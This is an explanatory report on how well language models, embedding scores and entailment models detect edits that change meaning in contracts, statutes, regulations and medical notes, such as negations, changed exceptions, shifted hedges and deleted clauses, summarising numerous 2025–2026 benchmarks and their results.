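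Adding "not" to a supplier's liability clause denies liability for hidden defects, while changing "all defects" to "some defects" leaves open whether the supplier is liable for them. Changing "shall" to "may" also leaves open a question that the original settled. Models often miss that a question is open.

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models could tell if a passage from a real confidentiality agreement proved a statement, contradicted it or left it open. With a plain prompt, the models were right 55.9% to 68.4% of the time, compared with 48% for always giving the most common answer. They confused proof with contradiction in under 3% of cases. Far more often, they treated a statement the passage left open as proved, which happened in 12% of all answers from DeepSeek-V3.2, 20% from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 30% from Llama 3.1 8B. A model that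 makes this mistake might still say that hidden defects are covered after an edit changes "all defects" to "some defects".

But a lawyer might accept some of these mistakes as valid readings. One agreement lets the recipient use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". Wang and colleagues ruled that this does not prove that the recipient is limited to purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not state the purpose of the disclosure. Their two annotators disagreed on 19% of the labels. Asking the models to translate the text into formal logic before answering raised Claude's score from 63.1% to 83.0% but lowered DeepSeek's from 68.4% to 64.2%.

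There is little direct evidence on quantifiers in legal text. Test designers have included quantifiers for decades, according to *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025), but often within broad categories such as "logic", so the results don't show how models do on each word. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026) created its own test of "all" against "some" because no suitable one existed, but that test uses pictures and word problems. *LEXFLIP* swaps "all" and "some" in statutes, but gives the reviewer both versions. There is no good recent test of "only" in contracts.

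### Unless and except

An exception reverses the outcome only for the cases it names. In the machine contract, "unless the Customer caused the defect" lifts the Supplier's duty for those defects only. "The Recipient shall not show the report to anyone except its auditors" lets only the auditors see it. Testing such a clause on an ordinary case will therefore give the same answer with or without the exception. Koreeda and Manning found in *ContractNLI* (2021), the collection that Wang and colleagues later relabelled, that "negations by exceptions" made contracts harder for models.

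Exceptions can have exceptions of their own. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested this with an invented law on spacecraft crews:

1. Crew members need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence.
2. People aged 60 or over are exempt.
3. The age exemption does not apply to orbital missions.
4. Anyone with 1,000 flight hours is exempt, whatever their age or mission.

The requirement therefore applies when this is true:

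not [(aged 60 or over and not orbital) or 1,000 hours]

Most of the tested models treated the exemption for experienced pilots as if it depended on age. A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence is exempt under the fourth rule, but in March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this person every time. Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 spacecraft cases right. When the researchers ran the seven failed cases ten more times each, it got all 70 answers wrong. GPT-5.4 got all 68 cases right.

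The researchers then tried a prompt that told Opus 4.6 to consider each exemption independently. The prompt reduced wrongful rejections from seven to four but caused 20 wrongful approvals. Telling a model to look harder for exceptions can therefore make it find ones that don't apply.

Most of these failures soon disappeared. In April, Opus 4.6, tested under the same model name, scored 67 out of 68, and the newer Opus 4.7 scored 68. Simpson and colleagues then wrote 20 harder cases about construction insurance. Opus 4.7 got 18 right. GPT-5.4 got 19 right when it answered immediately and all 20 when it reasoned first. One of Opus 4.7's two errors concerned a project worth £499 million, just under a £500 million threshold in the policy.

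The researchers work at Aethis, a company developing a rule engine to apply rules instead of language models. They wrote the spacecraft and insurance rules themselves, but they had little reason to make the language models look good. The near-perfect later scores are therefore fairly convincing evidence that strong models can follow several layers of exceptions when the rules are short and the facts are clearly laid out.

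*OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 9,765 problems about which property a bankrupt person can keep. Performance dropped sharply when the solution needed more steps or the facts included distracting statements. In both studies, the models had to apply the rules as written, and neither study tested whether a model would notice a changed exception.

### Might, probably and certainly

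In a report, "may" usually expresses possibility rather than permission. A stronger claim implies a weaker one, so "probably" implies "might", but not the reverse. The benchmark by Hasan and colleagues tests such inferences with 14,320 prompts, and the researchers switched off the models' reasoning wherever they could. On questions without negation, Claude Opus 4.7 accepted 89% of the valid inferences and rejected 87% of the invalid ones, such as inferring "probably" from "might". Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 99% of the valid inferences but rejected only 65% of the invalid ones.

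As the previous section noted, accuracy also depends on how a question is negated. The 29 models averaged 52.3% when the negation was a prefix ("Is it incorrect that ...?") and 33.6% when it was a separate word ("Is it not correct that ...?"). Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5% with the prefix and 17.5% with the separate word, and Opus 4.7 scored 78.1% and 20.8%.

Much of this drop may come from the question rather than the models. Suppose Ann must be at a party, and someone asks, "Is it not correct that she will probably be there?" The benchmark's correct answer is "no". But people often use this form to invite agreement, and then "yes" means that she will probably be there. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity. Swapping "yes" and "no" in the answer key to match that reading gives Sonnet 82.5% and Opus 79.2%, close to their results with the prefix. Both models seem to have understood the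 sentence but read the question in its conversational sense. A model's "yes" to "Is it not correct that the Supplier is liable?" is ambiguous in the same way.

### When the model makes the edit

Models also change the strength of claims when they rewrite a text. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Half of the radiology sentences contained a hedge such as "suggests" or "compatible with". Models paraphrased each sentence or rewrote it for a new audience, as a newspaper report or a simple explanation for a patient. One radiology sentence gave a chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone. Qwen3 8B's paraphrase gave the disease as the cause.

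To measure the shift, the researchers used GPT-5.4 mini as a model judge, a language model prompted to grade or compare texts. They gave it the original and the rewrite without labeling which was which, and asked it which expressed the main finding with more certainty and whether the difference was slight or clear. They ran each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as ties. In addition, 129 people judged 240 pairs in total. The model's ratings correlated better with the human consensus (0.47) than the average person's did (0.34), though people agreed with one another only weakly.

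Five mostly small models changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of the scientific findings when they simply paraphrased them, and of 24% to 38% of the radiology sentences. The researchers also tested larger models on two of the tasks:

| Model | News rewrites: certainty changed | News rewrites: certainty raised | Radiology paraphrases: certainty changed | Radiology paraphrases: certainty raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
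| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 19.0% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 27.4% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 18.6% | 15.5% |

Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, but when writing news, GPT-5.4 lowered it twice as often as it raised it. Repeated paraphrasing can make the problem worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Telling the models to preserve meaning and certainty, and to add nothing unsupported, reduced the share of altered scientific paraphrases from 50.6% to 40.1% and made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common.

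These figures include slight shifts in tone, so they are not the rate at which models turn "may" into "is". The news format may also explain some of the changes, since human-written news reports of the scientific findings differed from the originals in 23.9% of cases by the same measure. The study has no legal texts, so it does not show how often a model would turn "may" into "must" while tidying up a contract. Models might be more likely to weaken duties than to strengthen them. *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-generated text uses "must", "should" and "have to" less than people do today, but it compared word frequencies and did not test what happens to a "must" during rewriting.

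A model that drops a "may" while paraphrasing might still notice the missing word if asked to compare the two versions. GPT-5.4 mini, the judge in the study by Belem and colleagues, changed the certainty of 39.5% of findings when it rewrote them as news, but its judgments agreed reasonably well with human opinion when it compared other models' rewrites with the originals.

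## When both versions are available, can scores and models tell that the meaning changed?

`diff` finds every word that changed between two versions of a document, so the harder part of comparing them is deciding which changes alter the meaning. Engineers often leave this to a similarity score, which is supposed to measure how close two texts are in meaning. The most common scores mostly measure shared wording, and they rate a reversed clause as almost identical to the original. Language models that read both versions together do much better, but their results depend on what the prompt asks for and on whether the matching passages are already side by side.

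### Four ways to compare two texts

Embedding similarity, introduced earlier, is usually the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of the two texts, u and v:

cosine = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

A cosine of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. According to *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026), search systems usually accept two texts as a match when their cosine is above a fixed cut-off. The paper lists several differences that this method handles badly, including negation and swapped subjects and objects. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example from a long sentence about research grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96, but negating one of the sentences gave 0.98, so the reversal appeared closer in meaning than the mild rewording.

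BERTScore compares texts token by token. It gives every token its own embedding, which also reflects the words around it, and finds the most similar token in the other text. For a text A with n tokens and a text B, it calculates:

score from A to B = (1/n) × sum, over every token a in A, of the highest cosine between a and any token in B

It then does the same from B to A and combines the two results into an F1 score. This gives credit for synonyms, which a count of shared words would miss, but *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) notes that embedding-based scores remain weak on negation. One reason is that the score is an average over all tokens. Suppose a clause has 30 tokens, 29 of them match perfectly, and "may" matches "shall" at 0.7. The score is (29 + 0.7)/30, or 0.99. In a text ten times as long, the same edit would leave it at 0.999.

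An entailment model reads two texts together and estimates the probability that the first implies the second. *Focus On Facts* (2026) gives the example that "A person in an orange shirt reaching up" implies "A person is reaching up", but not the reverse. Cosine similarity is the same in both orders, so it cannot show which text implies the other. Two-way entailment runs the model in each direction and keeps the lower probability. That probability should be low for an edit between "The Tenant must repaint" and "The Tenant may repaint", because being required to repaint implies being allowed to, but not the reverse.

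Model judges and entailment models read both versions together and can link each word to its counterpart, whereas an embedding model compresses each text into a single embedding before the two are compared.

### One-word edits to Quebec statutes

Baral tested all four methods on LEXFLIP, the 373 altered statute sentences described earlier. The sentences are in French and come from Quebec's Automobile Insurance Act and Highway Safety Code. An automatic grammar check removed edits that read badly, so that no scorer could succeed by detecting clumsy French.

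Each scorer compared the original sentence with an exact copy, with the altered version and with an unrelated sentence from the same statutes. Baral then calculated what share of the scorer's range the edit used up:

margin = (score for copy − score for altered version) / (score for copy − score for unrelated sentence)

A margin of 0 means that a reversed clause scores the same as an exact copy, and a margin of 1 means that it scores the same as an unrelated sentence. For one version of BERTScore, the margin is (1.000 − 0.982)/(1.000 − 0.193), or 0.022.

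| Scorer | Exact copy | Altered clause | Unrelated sentence | Margin | Altered clauses scored below the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 | 93.3% |
| Model judge (DeepSeek) | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 | 86.3% |
| Shared words | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 | 99.2% |
| Best embedding (LaBSE) | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 0.039 | 100% |
| BERTScore (CamemBERTv2) | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 | 100% |
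| Difference in length | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.718 | 0.011 | 11.3% |

The embedding and BERTScore methods did worse than a simple count of shared words. They scored every altered clause below the exact copy, so a cut-off just under 1 would catch all 373 edits. But it would presumably also flag most harmless rewordings, as `diff` already does without a model.

The model judge had the opposite problem. Its scores usually fell a long way, but about 14% of the reversed clauses (around 51) scored as high as an exact copy, so a reviewer relying on the scores would miss them.

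Two-way entailment had the largest margin, and both directions contributed, since either one alone had a margin below 0.48. However, it gave an average probability of only 0.78 that a sentence implies itself. Developers often require a metric to give identical sentences a near-perfect score, and the entailment model did so for just 1.3% of them. Baral points out that this requirement would have excluded the metric that responded most to the law. But a tool that scores exact copies this low may also raise many false alarms.

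Some kinds of edit lowered the scores much more than others:

| Edit | Pairs | Average margin over 13 scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Negation removed | 21 | 0.333 |
| "Before" and "after" swapped | 9 | 0.272 |
| Amount multiplied by ten | 21 | 0.256 |
| "Must" becomes "may" | 82 | 0.241 |
| "May" becomes "must" | 111 | 0.167 |
| "All" becomes "some" | 42 | 0.153 |
| "And" and "or" swapped | 53 | 0.069 |
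| Insurer and insured swapped | 14 | 0.035 |

These averages include the insensitive metrics, so they are a poor guide to how well a good judge would do on each edit, but the order of the edits is still informative. Swapping insurer and insured reverses who owes what to whom, yet it had the smallest effect, perhaps because the French words (*assureur* and *assuré*) look alike and appear in the same contexts.

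The judge also scored the same edit very differently depending on its direction, averaging 4.72 on a ten-point scale when "must" became "may" and 8.02 when "may" became "must". Baral concludes that the judge was grading how severe the change was rather than whether the two clauses were equivalent. The scores look wrong even as a measure of severity, because changing "may" to "must" creates a legal duty, yet the judge rated it the milder change.

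Much of the judge's leniency came from its instructions. The prompt followed a rubric that deducts one point for each legal error, and a complete reversal can count as one error. When Baral replaced the rubric with a bare instruction, the margin rose from 0.421 to 0.687, while repeating the same prompt changed it by only 0.002. (Baral does not explain why the rubric prompt scored 0.421 in this comparison and 0.370 in the main test.) With the simpler prompt, the judge was about as sensitive as two-way entailment. The difference between "must" and "may" remained under every prompt.

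Comparing the other metrics with human ratings would not have revealed their weakness. Baral also tested the metrics on 297 insurance clauses that GPT-4 Turbo had simplified. Five law students had rated how well each simplified clause preserved the original meaning. The difference in word count between the two versions correlated with the students' average rating at 0.64, while no embedding, BERTScore or entailment metric got above 0.48. Omissions were the most common error, so shorter versions tended to be worse. A company that chose the metric closest to human ratings would therefore choose the difference in word count, which has the lowest margin on reversed clauses.

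LEXFLIP's most important limit is that it included no harmless rewordings, so a scorer that reacted strongly to any change would have had an excellent margin. Entailment models also train on many contrasts involving negation, quantifiers and opposites, so the winning score may partly reflect that training. Baral tested only one judge model, made the edits from templates, and did not ask lawyers to confirm that each edit changes the law.

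### Adding harmless rewordings

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested a working software system that used embeddings to check whether a rewritten instruction still meant the same thing. The system flagged a rewrite when the cosine similarity between the two versions fell below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that broke the meaning, and it caught none of them. Their cosines ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997. One rewrite changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, and scored 0.96.

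A stricter cut-off would not have fixed this, because people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but restate it faithfully by choosing new words. In Frias's examples, natural reversals had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, compared with about 0.06 for full restatements. Frias measured the effect with AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen faithful version gets a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen reversal, so 0.5 is chance. With natural wording, AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of embedding set-up and task, meaning that every reversal scored as more similar to the original than every faithful restatement did.

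Frias then built a fairer test in which faithful and reversed versions overlapped equally with the original. The two best embedding models could tell them apart, with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.90. So some embeddings contain information about whether a sentence has been reversed, but in ordinary use the effect of wording outweighs it. The audited system's set-up still scored near chance on the fairer test.

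Two-way entailment looks less impressive in Frias's tests than in LEXFLIP. An entailment model that Frias tried as a replacement had an AUROC of 0.831 on one set of instructions and 0.533 on another set written in a separate session. Frias's test sets are all small, and one person labelled them. The second set had only 30 reversals and 10 faithful versions, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.36 to 0.71, so the model may be somewhat better than chance. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on LEXFLIP's 0.670 outside Quebec statutes.

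Developers nevertheless build similar cut-offs into popular toolkits for building applications on language models. A LlamaIndex component accepts an answer as correct at a cosine of 0.8, and a LangChain filter discards a document as redundant at 0.95. Frias looked at the test suites for four such components and found no case in which two texts shared their wording but called for opposite decisions.

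### What a model judge's score means

Language models used as judges can detect a reversal and still give the two documents a high similarity score. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) had seven models rate the similarity of two documents from 0 to 100. The documents were Wikipedia extracts of up to 19 sentences, identical except for one sentence in which the researchers had inserted a "not", swapped "and" with "or", or replaced a name, place or date.

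All seven judges lowered their scores most for negation, as the scorers in LEXFLIP did on average, and least for swaps of "and" and "or". Their scores for reversed meanings varied widely. For a single sentence and its negation, average scores ranged from 18 for GPT-4o and Gemma 4 to 52 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In documents of 15 to 19 sentences, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a score of 90 or more to 99% of the pairs with a negated sentence, while the much older GPT-4o did so for only 16%.

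The newer model may still have noticed the edits, since 95 out of 100 is a reasonable similarity score for documents that share 18 of 19 sentences. But similarity is the wrong thing to measure when checking a contract, because one reversed sentence can matter more than the other 18 combined. A company that replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol and kept its alert threshold at 90 would start missing almost all of these reversals.

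Aksoy and colleagues tried other prompts on Gemma 4. Documents with a negated sentence averaged 81 under the original scoring guide. The average was 91 when the researchers removed the descriptions of each score band, and 64 when they used a guide based on equivalence instead of shared topics. Even the equivalence guide did not solve everything, since Gemma put 75% of the documents with a swapped "and" or "or" in the band for "completely equivalent" texts. (Some of those swaps may really have been harmless.)

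To make the comparison more objective, another prompt had Gemma turn each document into a list of facts, each with a subject, relation and object, and a program counted how many facts the two lists shared. This failed badly because Gemma often worded the same fact differently. Pairs of identical documents averaged only 58 out of 100, and an altered pair outscored an identical pair of the same length 37% to 41% of the time.

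Asking a model directly whether the meaning changed seems to work better than computing a similarity score. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) gave models restaurant reviews before and after crowdworkers edited them, and asked whether the opinion of the food or the service was the same in both versions. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b agreed with the majority of human readers on 92% of pairs, about as often as one reader agreed with the others. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, agreed on 77% to 84%, and most of its disagreements were changes it reported that people did not see. A change of opinion in a restaurant review is easier to recognise than a change in a statute, but someone checking a legal document could ask the same kind of question, such as whether either party gains or loses a right.

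The model also has to see both versions in the same prompt, because grading each version separately and comparing the grades can miss a change in meaning. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), seven judges rated whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, seeing one version at a time. Their verdicts changed for only 32% of the edits that human annotators had confirmed made a claim stronger or broader, so a reviewer who compared separate grades would miss about two-thirds of them. Verdicts also changed for 5.5% of harmless edits. Among the edits that made a claim stronger or broader, the rate was 45% when the edit strengthened a quantifier and 21% when it removed a hedge such as "may".

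### Real amendments, marked phrase by phrase

Real amendments often reword a passage, add a condition and change a rule at the same time, while planted edits usually leave the rest of the text unchanged. *Fine-Grained Semantic Comparison of Legal Documents using LLMs* (Rykov, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) introduces LegDiff, a test built from 154 pairs of paragraphs in nine Russian legal codes, before and after amendment. Annotators marked 85 contradictions, 111 additions and 262 passages with the same meaning. A model had to divide both paragraphs into phrases, match the phrases and label each match.

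The researchers ran the test twice, once with the unchanged passages in their original wording and once with those passages paraphrased, so that the changes in meaning were mixed with harmless changes in wording. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the paraphrases, and people checked them. The plain text comparison in the table is a standard Python tool similar to `diff`, and the researchers counted every replacement it found as a contradiction. The figures are F1 scores out of 100.

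| Method | Contradictions, original wording | Contradictions, reworded | Additions, original wording | Additions, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text comparison | 40.2 | 7.6 | 60.2 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 23.1 | 10.6 | 46.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B with extra training | 22.1 | 10.1 | 54.7 | 50.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.8 | 23.2 | 68.2 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.4 | 29.8 | 70.5 | 72.5 |

(The overall averages that Rykov and colleagues print for GPT-5.2 do not match its scores for the separate labels, so the separate scores are the ones to use.)

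When passages with unchanged meaning also kept their wording, GPT-5.2 was barely better at finding contradictions than a tool with no understanding of language. On a smaller English version with 31 contradictions, the tool scored slightly higher, 43.6 to 41.2. When those passages were reworded, the tool found replacements everywhere and could not tell which ones mattered, so its score fell sharply, while GPT-5.2 kept about two-thirds of its score. Models are therefore most useful when an amendment mixes real changes with new phrasing.

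A strict marking rule explains much of the low score of 29.8. A model's phrase counts only if its word overlap with the annotators' phrase is at least 0.8 in both versions. Suppose the annotators marked "30 days" and the model marked "within 30 days". The phrases share two of three distinct words, an overlap of 0.67, so the answer fails and counts as both a missed contradiction and a false alarm. The rule lowers scores most for contradictions because they are the shortest passages, where a single extra word changes the overlap more.

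Lowering the required overlap to 0.25 raises GPT-5.2's score on reworded contradictions from 29.8 to 51.1, and raising it to 0.99 reduces the score to 17.0. More than 20 points therefore depend on exactly where a phrase begins and ends, which hardly matters to a lawyer who will read the whole sentence. The model still makes many errors under the lenient threshold, though some may reflect doubtful labels, since the annotators agreed on only 71.2% of the markings before a moderator settled the rest.

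The label "contradiction" also covers only some of the edits that reverse meaning. LegDiff counts a new condition or limitation as an addition, and the best models found additions much more reliably than contradictions. Inserting "unless the Customer complains in writing" would count as an addition, although it could remove the Supplier's duty in most cases.

Extra training on 907 artificial examples did not help Qwen2.5 find contradictions, but it raised the model's score on recognising reworded passages with the same meaning from 46.4 to 64.6. Such training would reduce false alarms without catching more edits.

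### Matching provisions between versions of a regulation

Every comparison so far gave the model two passages that were already matched. With a long regulation, someone first has to work out which old provision became which new one. *RegTrack* (Yu, Li and Ostarek, 2026) measured matching and comparing separately on 4,772 pairs from successive versions of six EU acts. Annotators labelled each pair as unchanged, reworded, changed in meaning, updated only in its references, added or deleted.

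The pairs show how hard it is to judge whether the meaning changed from how much the wording changed. In one pair, "SMEs" became "small and medium-sized enterprises" and "the Community scheme" became "the EU ETS", but nobody's duties changed. In another, most of a long sentence stayed the same, but a rule about aircraft operators now covered shipping companies too.

When the researchers supplied the matching provisions, the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 labelled them very well. Its macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the separate labels and gives each label equal weight, was 0.916. Its F1 for changes in meaning was 0.973. Part of this success comes from the material, since real legislators rarely amend a law just to improve its style. In the full collection, 266 of the 347 matched provisions with altered text had changed in meaning. A reviewer who flagged every altered provision would have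 an F1 of about 0.87 without reading any of them. But DeepSeek also had an F1 of 0.923 for harmless rewordings, and that reviewer would score 0. (Rewordings are rare, with 71 in the whole collection and fewer in the test set, so this figure is imprecise.)

When DeepSeek also had to find the matching provision, its macro-F1 fell to 0.568 and its F1 for changes in meaning fell from 0.973 to 0.394. In a separate test of matching alone, it found the right counterpart for 86% of unchanged provisions and 72% of those that had changed in meaning, but it recognised only 39% of deleted provisions as having no counterpart. Pairing a deleted provision with a similar one that survived makes the two look like a single provision whose meaning changed, which probably explains many of the false alarms.

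An embedding model had the best overall result on the combined task, with a macro-F1 of 0.600, because it did better on the rare harmless rewordings. This does not show that embeddings are better than language models at tracking legal change. On changes in meaning, the embedding model had an F1 of 0.393, the same as DeepSeek, while the language model gpt-oss-120b had the highest F1, at 0.504.

These figures may overstate how hard matching is, because the models received the provisions without their article and paragraph numbers, and amended laws usually keep most of their numbering. The researchers' software first paired provisions with the same number and used text similarity only for the rest. Yu and colleagues did not test a system that matches by number and then asks a language model to label the result. Such a system would probably do much better on most provisions and have trouble mainly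 where an amendment moves, splits or merges them.

*DOCKET* (2026), a US project that compares proposed federal rules with their final versions, ran into the same difficulty. Its pipeline flagged 3,969 pairs as probable mismatches. GPT-5 mini reviewed them and judged 1,501 (38%) to be correct matches, though those judgments could also be wrong.

Matching is even harder when the versions are in different languages, because `diff` is no use. For *SwissGov-RSD*, Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025) collected 224 Swiss government web pages in English, German, French and Italian, and had students mark the words that differed in meaning. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with human labels at 0.43 on artificial English–German examples but only 0.04 on the real pages. A simple method that matched each word to its closest counterpart, as BERTScore does, reached 0.21 on those pages. Current models answering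 an ordinary question might do far better, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the test required a number for every word. Even so, the drop from artificial to real examples suggests that tests using only planted edits may overstate how well models do on real documents.

### Dividing the work

`diff` can find every changed character, and in numbered documents software can also match most of the provisions. Software should do both jobs because a language model can overlook a word. The model should then compare the matched versions to judge whether the meaning changed. DeepSeek's results on matched EU provisions suggest that current models are good at distinguishing changes in meaning from changes in style, at least in ordinary amendments that nobody has tried to disguise.

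*AMEND++* (2026) divides the work roughly this way for changes to the rules on who may join a clinical trial. Software extracts the differences, and models then check them using three separate prompts, each for one type of change. The prompts include only the extracted differences, which keeps them short, but the models could miss a change's effects elsewhere, such as the deadlines that move when a contract redefines "business day". A safer prompt would include the differences, the full provision in both versions, and any clause that uses the altered term.

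Cost is no longer a good reason to check only a sample of changes. *DOCKET* used GPT-5 mini to sort 12,812 changes into 14 types, including exceptions added and exceptions removed, for a total of $2.57. The low price is not evidence of how many it sorted correctly. At that price, a reviewer can afford to send every altered provision to a much stronger model and ask about each more than once.

Neither software nor models can yet reliably match provisions after a major reorganisation, or pick out the exact words in a rewritten passage that reverse a rule. In both cases, a person still has to read the old and new text in full.

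## Do models notice when an exception or safeguard has been deleted?

A deletion can be harder to notice than other edits because the altered text contains no wrong word to point at. Suppose a contract includes this (invented) clause:

> The Supplier's liability shall not exceed $50,000, except for gross negligence.

Gross negligence is extreme carelessness, such as ignoring repeated warnings that a machine will catch fire. If the machine then burns down a $2 million factory, the exception lets the Customer claim the full loss. Without the last four words, the Customer can claim at most $50,000. The shortened sentence, "The Supplier's liability shall not exceed $50,000", is still complete and ordinary, and all its words come from the original.

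A reviewer with both versions can find the deletion only by checking that each part of the original has a counterpart in the altered version. Checking each part of the altered version against the original will miss the deletion, because every remaining part has a match.

### Finding missing lines

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) were the first to clearly measure how well models notice deletions, in *AbsenceBench*. They collected 4,302 poems, number sequences and GitHub pull requests (proposed code changes, shown as lists of added and removed lines). They deleted about 10% of the lines, gave 14 models both versions and asked which lines were missing. They scored the answers by F1, which also penalizes wrongly listed lines, because a model could find every missing line by copying out the whole original.

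| Model | Average | Pull requests | Poems | Number sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 71.2% | 30.9% | 87.3% | 95.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 69.6% | 40.0% | 72.7% | 96.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 35.7% | 73.5% | 91.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | 36.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 39.4% | 38.4% | 48.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.7% | 17.3% | 4.9% | 21.9% |

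No model scored above 40.0% on pull requests. Reasoning added about 8,000 tokens per answer, more than the average prompt's 5,000, but raised Claude's average score by only 2.7 points and Gemini's by 7.6.

Inserted lines were much easier to find. Three of the models scored about 99.5% on poems with added lines and at least 86.2% on pull requests. But the added lines came from a dataset of Harry Potter text, so a model could pick them out of a pull request without looking at the original. Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Uncanny Valley*, ran a fairer comparison on commercial contracts, pull requests and mathematics problems, with invented insertions written in the style of each. Insertions were still easier to find than deletions. (Some may still have stood out. One inserted clause mentions a "Vantedge Capital", which was presumably not a party to the contract.)

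Fu and colleagues also varied the share of deleted lines and found that models scored lower when fewer lines were missing, which matters because someone tampering with a contract may well delete only one thing. They suggest that a long gap lets a model copy out several lines in a row. Part of the effect may be arithmetic, because false alarms lower precision more when there are fewer deletions to find. A model that lists ten wrong lines has a precision of 83% if it also finds 50 real deletions, but 9% if it finds the single line that was deleted.

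These tests removed whole lines, whereas deleting "except for gross negligence" leaves most of the sentence in place, which could make the edit easier or harder to detect. Removing a negation is also a deletion, yet it lowered the scores more than any other edit in Baral's test on Quebec statutes.

### Is attention to blame?

Fu and colleagues attribute the low scores to attention, which has no token to draw on where a line has been deleted. To test this, they marked each gap with either the words "missing line" or a row of underscores. The scores of three models rose by an average of 35.7% in relative terms, or about 16 percentage points. With the "missing line" marker, for example, Llama 4 Maverick's average rose from 40.2% to 62.1%.

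This result fits the explanation but does not prove it. A marker gives the model a token to attend to, but it also reveals the number and position of the gaps, which would help any reader. A better test would tell the model which lines surround each gap without putting anything in the gap. The deleted line is also still in the original, where the model can attend to it. The model has to detect that this line has no match in the other version. Fu and colleagues call their explanation an initial hypothesis, and they did not examine the models' internal calculations.

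Later results make it unlikely that attention puts a fixed limit on how well models detect deletions. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a project on making AI tests easier to reproduce, reran AbsenceBench with Claude Sonnet 4, a slightly newer model. Newer models still use attention, but Claude Sonnet 4 scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on number sequences.

Its score on pull requests was still only 44.7% because it reported many lines as missing that had not been deleted. It found 99.9% of the deleted lines, but its precision was 28.8%. On average it listed 13 lines per pull request when fewer than four were missing. With a less specific prompt it listed 26, and its score fell to 23.4%.

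These scores are probably higher than a user would get from a single request. The first full run scored 71.3% with all the documents pooled. The score rose to 96.1% after the researchers split the work into batches, checked for missing answers and reran the failed batches.

### Newer models and simple tools

The 2025 scores are a poor guide to current models. In June 2026 the official leaderboard for AbsenceBench (*Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*) still had Gemini 2.5 Flash in first place. Tong and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, all released in late 2025, and found the task was still far from solved. GPT-5.2 usually did best. Reasoning consistently improved GPT-5.2's results on contracts but mostly didn't help Gemini 3 Flash.

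The main experiment added stray spaces inside words, as scanning software sometimes does ("int er national"). A moderate number of these spaces lowered the models' scores more than a space between every letter did, and including three worked examples in the prompt did not solve the problem. This matters when comparing a scanned contract with a digital draft. `diff` can ignore such spaces if the user selects that option and the line breaks match.

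Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program could solve their entire test. Many current models can write and run one. *What Counts as a Mistake?* (2026) covers a real version of the poetry task, finding mistakes in transcripts of people reciting the Quran from memory. A plain `diff` had an F1 of 94% on omissions but only 52.5% across all ten types of mistake, because it could not identify eight of them. The coding agents Claude Code (with Claude Fable 5.1) and Codex (with GPT-6 Astra) both reached 89.2% across all types.

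That comparison does not show how much of the agents' success came from running code. An agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120B scored 14.3%, so being an agent is not enough to do well. But when both versions are available as text, a model can run `diff` to find deletions instead of reading for them.

### One missing fact in a doctor's note

Sometimes a reviewer has no earlier version of a document but does have the source it should reflect. For example, doctors increasingly use AI scribes, which draft a medical note from a recorded consultation, and companies use model judges to check the notes against the transcripts. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether these judges notice a missing fact. Such omissions are important because they made up 54% to 86% of all errors in these notes in three earlier audits by people.

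The researchers could not simply treat existing doctors' notes as correct. They audited 98 from public collections, and every one differed from its own transcript in at least one way that mattered. So they built their own pairs:

1. A model listed the medical facts in a transcript, and three model critics checked the list.
2. The researchers used the list to repair the note, which gave them a clean version.
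3. They removed one fact, such as an allergy to an antibiotic, to make a faulty twin.
4. Models from different developers checked that the fact was gone and that the note still read naturally.

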